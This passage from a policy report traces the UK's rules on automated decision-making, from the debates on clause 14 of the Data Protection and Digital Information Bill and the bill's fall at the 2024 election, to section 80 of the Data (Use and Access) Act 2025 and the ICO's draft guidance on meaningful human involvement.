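Clause 7 would have made it easier to refuse people access to their own data. *New data legislation will weaken our rights*, published by the Legal Action Group, calls access a "gateway right" because people who do not know what an organisation holds cannot use their other rights. Monaghan added that fees would shut out people on low incomes. At report stage, Labour listed the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the TUC and Which? among the opponents of the new test. But Edwards told the committee that the term "vexatious" had a long history in case law and that he was confident his office could apply it.

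He did want clearer criteria for "high risk", the term that would have decided when an organisation had to keep records or assess risks, and suggested that Parliament might set them. At report stage, Bryant cited the ICO's view when he proposed keeping the existing definition. Whittingdale said this would restore a burden the government was trying to remove, and Bryant lost the vote by 275 to 198.

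These changes could all have affected a dismissed courier at once. The company might have refused a request for the data behind the accusation, and its risk assessment might have included little about how the system worked. Peacock asked Whittingdale whether the government had assessed the bill's combined effect on people's ability to use their rights. He replied that the ICO would provide guidance on which activities were high-risk.

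## How the bill fell and how its clause became law

The clause on automated decisions reached the House of Lords as clause 14. Peers argued over it in committee but never voted on it, because the 2024 general election ended the bill first. The next government put nearly the same clause into its own Act.

### Clause 14 in the Lords

Peers gave the bill its second reading on 19 December 2023. The bill then spent seven days in Grand Committee between 20 March and 24 April 2024. Any peer can speak in a Grand Committee, but there are no votes, so peers use it to question ministers and vote at report stage instead.

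Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024) contains the transcript of the longest recorded exchange on ministers' powers, which took place on 27 March. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted the clause removed, partly because it required no safeguards before a decision was made. He also pointed to the government's impact assessment. It put the compliance savings from the AI and machine learning changes, which were among the bill's most disputed, at about £7.3 million, or about 2% of the £295 million for all the bill's reforms.

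Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, told the minister that "safeguards do not constitute a right". She argued that by keeping stricter rules for special category data, the government had admitted that the ordinary safeguards were inadequate. That doesn't quite follow, since a government can think the ordinary rules adequate and still want more protection for health records. She then argued more convincingly that an AI system can infer someone's health or finances from their neighbourhood, shopping or search results, so a decision can be just as intrusive without using special category data.

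Baroness Harding, a Conservative, supported automated decisions but also wanted the clause removed, because she thought hardly anyone had scrutinised it. She had once believed the government's policy was not to regulate AI, but now saw that the bill would loosen existing regulation.

Viscount Camrose, the minister, denied this. He said the reforms simplified the rules "without watering down any of the protections", and that being less prescriptive would make AI safer. When Harding asked how, he replied that detailed rules encourage organisations to follow a process, whereas a focus on outcomes encourages them to take responsibility for the results. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, for Labour, asked where the outcomes were written down, and Camrose conceded that there was "no single list of outcomes". This weakened his argument, because an organisation can't be held to an outcome that nobody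 has specified.

Camrose had a better answer on telling people about automated decisions, which Whittingdale had handled poorly in the Commons. He said other parts of data protection law already required organisations to tell people that they used solely automated decisions and to explain the logic involved.

Jones focused on the word "varying" in Article 22D, which would have let ministers make regulations "adding or varying safeguards". The department had told the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks the powers that bills give to ministers, that it could not use this power to weaken protection. The committee was not convinced, and Jones agreed with it that "vary" could mean reduce. Her amendment 58, in UK Parliament's list of amendments, would have banned regulations that reduced the protections in Article 22C. Camrose said that he understood the concern, that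 the government did not intend to weaken the safeguards, and that it would look for a way to deal with the issue.

The committee agreed to the clause with two technical changes to the police rules. Clement-Jones withdrew his amendment but said most peers would want to keep asking whether the clause belonged in the bill. On 11 April, Camrose (2024) sent peers a letter answering questions from the first three days. According to the timeline in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill 2022-23*, its subjects included automated decisions, children's data and the disputed savings.

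### Why the bill fell

Parliament reprinted the amended bill as HL Bill 67 on 25 April. The parliamentary papers show that report stage had not begun when the bill fell, though accounts differ. Camrose (2024) told peers in a letter of 8 May that committee stage had ended. An amendment paper from UK Parliament lists changes to clause 14 "to be moved on Report", including one from Clement-Jones to extend the safeguards to decisions that were "solely or predominantly" automated. Parallel Parliament lists minutes for every committee day but none for report stage, only amendments that peers were still submitting on 22 May.

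Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, called a general election on 22 May 2024. The bill had survived one change of session through a carry-over motion in April 2023, and MPs passed another such motion in February 2024. But carry-over works only within a single Parliament, and a dissolution ends every unfinished bill. The bill could now pass only in the "wash-up", the last few days of a Parliament, when the government and opposition agree which bills to finish quickly, and they did not finish this one. The King prorogued Parliament on 24 May, which ended the session, and dissolved it on 30 May.

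The documents on the bill's timeline don't give a reason for leaving it out, but they suggest that the government had not abandoned it before the election. The Scottish Parliament consented to the bill on 9 May, and on 14 May another minister, Viscount Younger, wrote to peers about the plan to look for benefit fraud in data held by banks.

Any further explanation of why the bill fell is inference. The simplest explanation is lack of time. In two days, a bill of more than 150 clauses still had to pass two stages in the Lords and get the Commons' agreement to any changes. The opposition's objections may also have mattered, since a bill cannot get through the wash-up without the opposition's cooperation. Peers were still contesting clause 14 and the bank searches, and to let the bill through they would have had to give up their first chance to vote on either.

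### What Labour kept and dropped

Labour won the election and introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 23 October 2024. Jones, who had led for Labour against clause 14, was the minister who took its replacement through the Lords. The bill became law on 19 June 2025.

The new bill left out several provisions that critics thought would make decisions harder to challenge, including the "vexatious" test for refusing requests, and shorter risk assessments and lighter record-keeping for controllers. Labour also dropped the plan to replace data protection officers with a "senior responsible individual" from management, and the power for ministers to set strategic priorities for the ICO. It removed the bank searches too, although ministers later put a version of them in a separate bill on fraud. The new bill kept recognised legitimate interests, smart data, digital identity services and the new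 Information Commission. The government forecast a benefit of £10 billion over ten years, according to Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers*. The previous government had claimed £10.6 billion for its broader bill.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also kept the clause on automated decisions, as section 80. It defines meaningful human involvement and a significant decision as HL Bill 30 did. The four safeguards, the two conditions for using special category data and the ban on relying on a recognised legitimate interest are also the same, apart from small changes in drafting. The heading and text of the police rules include the technical amendments of March 2024.

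The main differences are in what ministers can do by regulations under Article 22D.

| Ministers' power | HL Bill 30, clause 14 | 2025 Act, section 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide when human involvement is, or is not, meaningful | Yes | Yes |
| Decide which decisions do, or do not, have a similarly significant effect | Yes | Yes |
| Amend the definitions in Article 22A | Yes | No express power |
| Amend the safeguards in Article 22C | Yes, by adding or varying | No |
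| Require extra safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Specify what satisfies a safeguard | What does and what does not | Only what does not |

As the last row shows, the old bill would have let ministers declare that a standard email was enough to inform someone about a decision. Under the Act, they can declare that such an email is not enough, but they cannot approve it. They can also set rules on how and when controllers must provide the safeguards, so regulations could set the deadline that Article 22C lacks. These changes, together with the ban on amending Article 22C, give Jones most of what she asked for in opposition.

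The Act does much less to limit ministers' power to decide what counts as human involvement. Ministers can no longer rewrite Article 22A, but they can still declare that a particular kind of sign-off is meaningful, which was Peacock's worry when she raised the Uber case. The police rules limit ministers even less, because they expressly let ministers amend the definitions.

### Reactions to the new clause

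Most critics of the old clause also objected to the new one. The Open Rights Group told MPs in *BRIEFING Data Use and Access Bill HoC Second Reading* (2025) that the bill would remove important protections for automated decisions and AI. *Computing* called the change perhaps the most contentious in the bill. Holmes, a Conservative peer who had tried to amend the old clause, called the new one "one of the more controversial elements" and recalled Clement-Jones saying that it "won't wash".

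Ministers presented the bill as a way to "harness the power of data for economic growth", a phrase Holmes quotes. Their impact assessment estimated that businesses would save about £4.7 million a year by needing less legal advice on AI. That is a small saving to weigh against the loss of a prohibition, but it leaves out whatever organisations gain by automating decisions they could not automate before.

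Lawyers and the regulator have since described the change more plainly than Camrose did. In Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, a solicitor at the law firm TLT calls the new framework "more permissive". The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Neither description fits well with the claim that the reform left every protection as strong as before.

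### The ICO's draft guidance

The new articles took full effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026).

The draft, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets a demanding standard for meaningful human involvement. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
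- have the authority and discretion to change it;
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits and a human looks at a case only if the customer complains, so the decisions are solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in its decisions. Organisations should keep a record of what the human did.

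A manager who approves a batch of job rejections unread would clearly fail this test. It is harder to judge a manager who reads each application but trusts the score beside it. Article 22A leaves open whether heavy reliance on profiling counts for or against passing the test, but the ICO treats it as a reason for caution, because profiling is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge. This addresses some of Labour's 2023 concern about partly automated decisions, but the draft sets no limit on how far a reviewer may trust a score.

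The draft also interprets "decision", which the law leaves undefined. A system makes a decision if it evaluates someone's data and reaches a conclusion, but not if it only applies a simple human rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Organisations may be tempted to say their systems only apply such rules. The ICO counts some less obvious cases as significant, such as a game that profiles children to keep them playing. If an organisation can't reliably tell which people a decision will seriously affect, it should apply the safeguards to everyone.

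### The ICO's estimates

The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), estimates that 44,000 UK businesses make automated decisions of this kind. The estimate is based on a 2024 survey in which 1% of businesses, but 10% of large ones, reported doing so. Reading the guidance would cost each organisation £111, or about £4.9 million in total.

Against this, the assessment lists a saving of £4.7 million a year on legal advice, which is the government's estimate for the Act. According to a footnote in the same document, the saving comes from the legislation, not the guidance. The ICO may be right to expect a net benefit overall, but this figure is not evidence for it.

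The 44,000 figure is also uncertain. The assessment acknowledges that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", which would put them outside the rules if a human is really involved. Among businesses using AI, 84% say they check its output and only 2% report no oversight, but such answers may be unreliable. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that, in the ICO's research on recruitment, many employers using automated tools were probably making solely automated decisions, and several did not realise or admit it.

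The assessment cites the Public Law Project's count of at least 55 automated tools in the public sector, ten of which make decisions affecting people's legal rights or entitlements, or decisions of similar weight. It also cites a survey in which 91% of adults were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input.

### A statutory code

Labour proposed a statutory code in amendment 75 and, in government, has required a broader one. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 oblige the regulator to prepare a code on AI and automated decisions, including the use of children's data. Arnold & Porter expect that courts will have to take the code into account, which they need not do with ordinary guidance.

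The regulations were made under section 124A of the Data Protection Act 2018, not Article 22D, so they do not change what counts as meaningful human involvement. They put no new duties on businesses either.

Neither the code nor the final guidance had been published by late 2026. The ICO first indicated that the guidance would appear in the summer, but its publication plan, *Technology*, later gave "Winter 2026". On 30 September, the Information Commission took over the ICO's work, as DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Stephanie Peacock, now a minister, was among those named on the announcement. The Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect until 2027.
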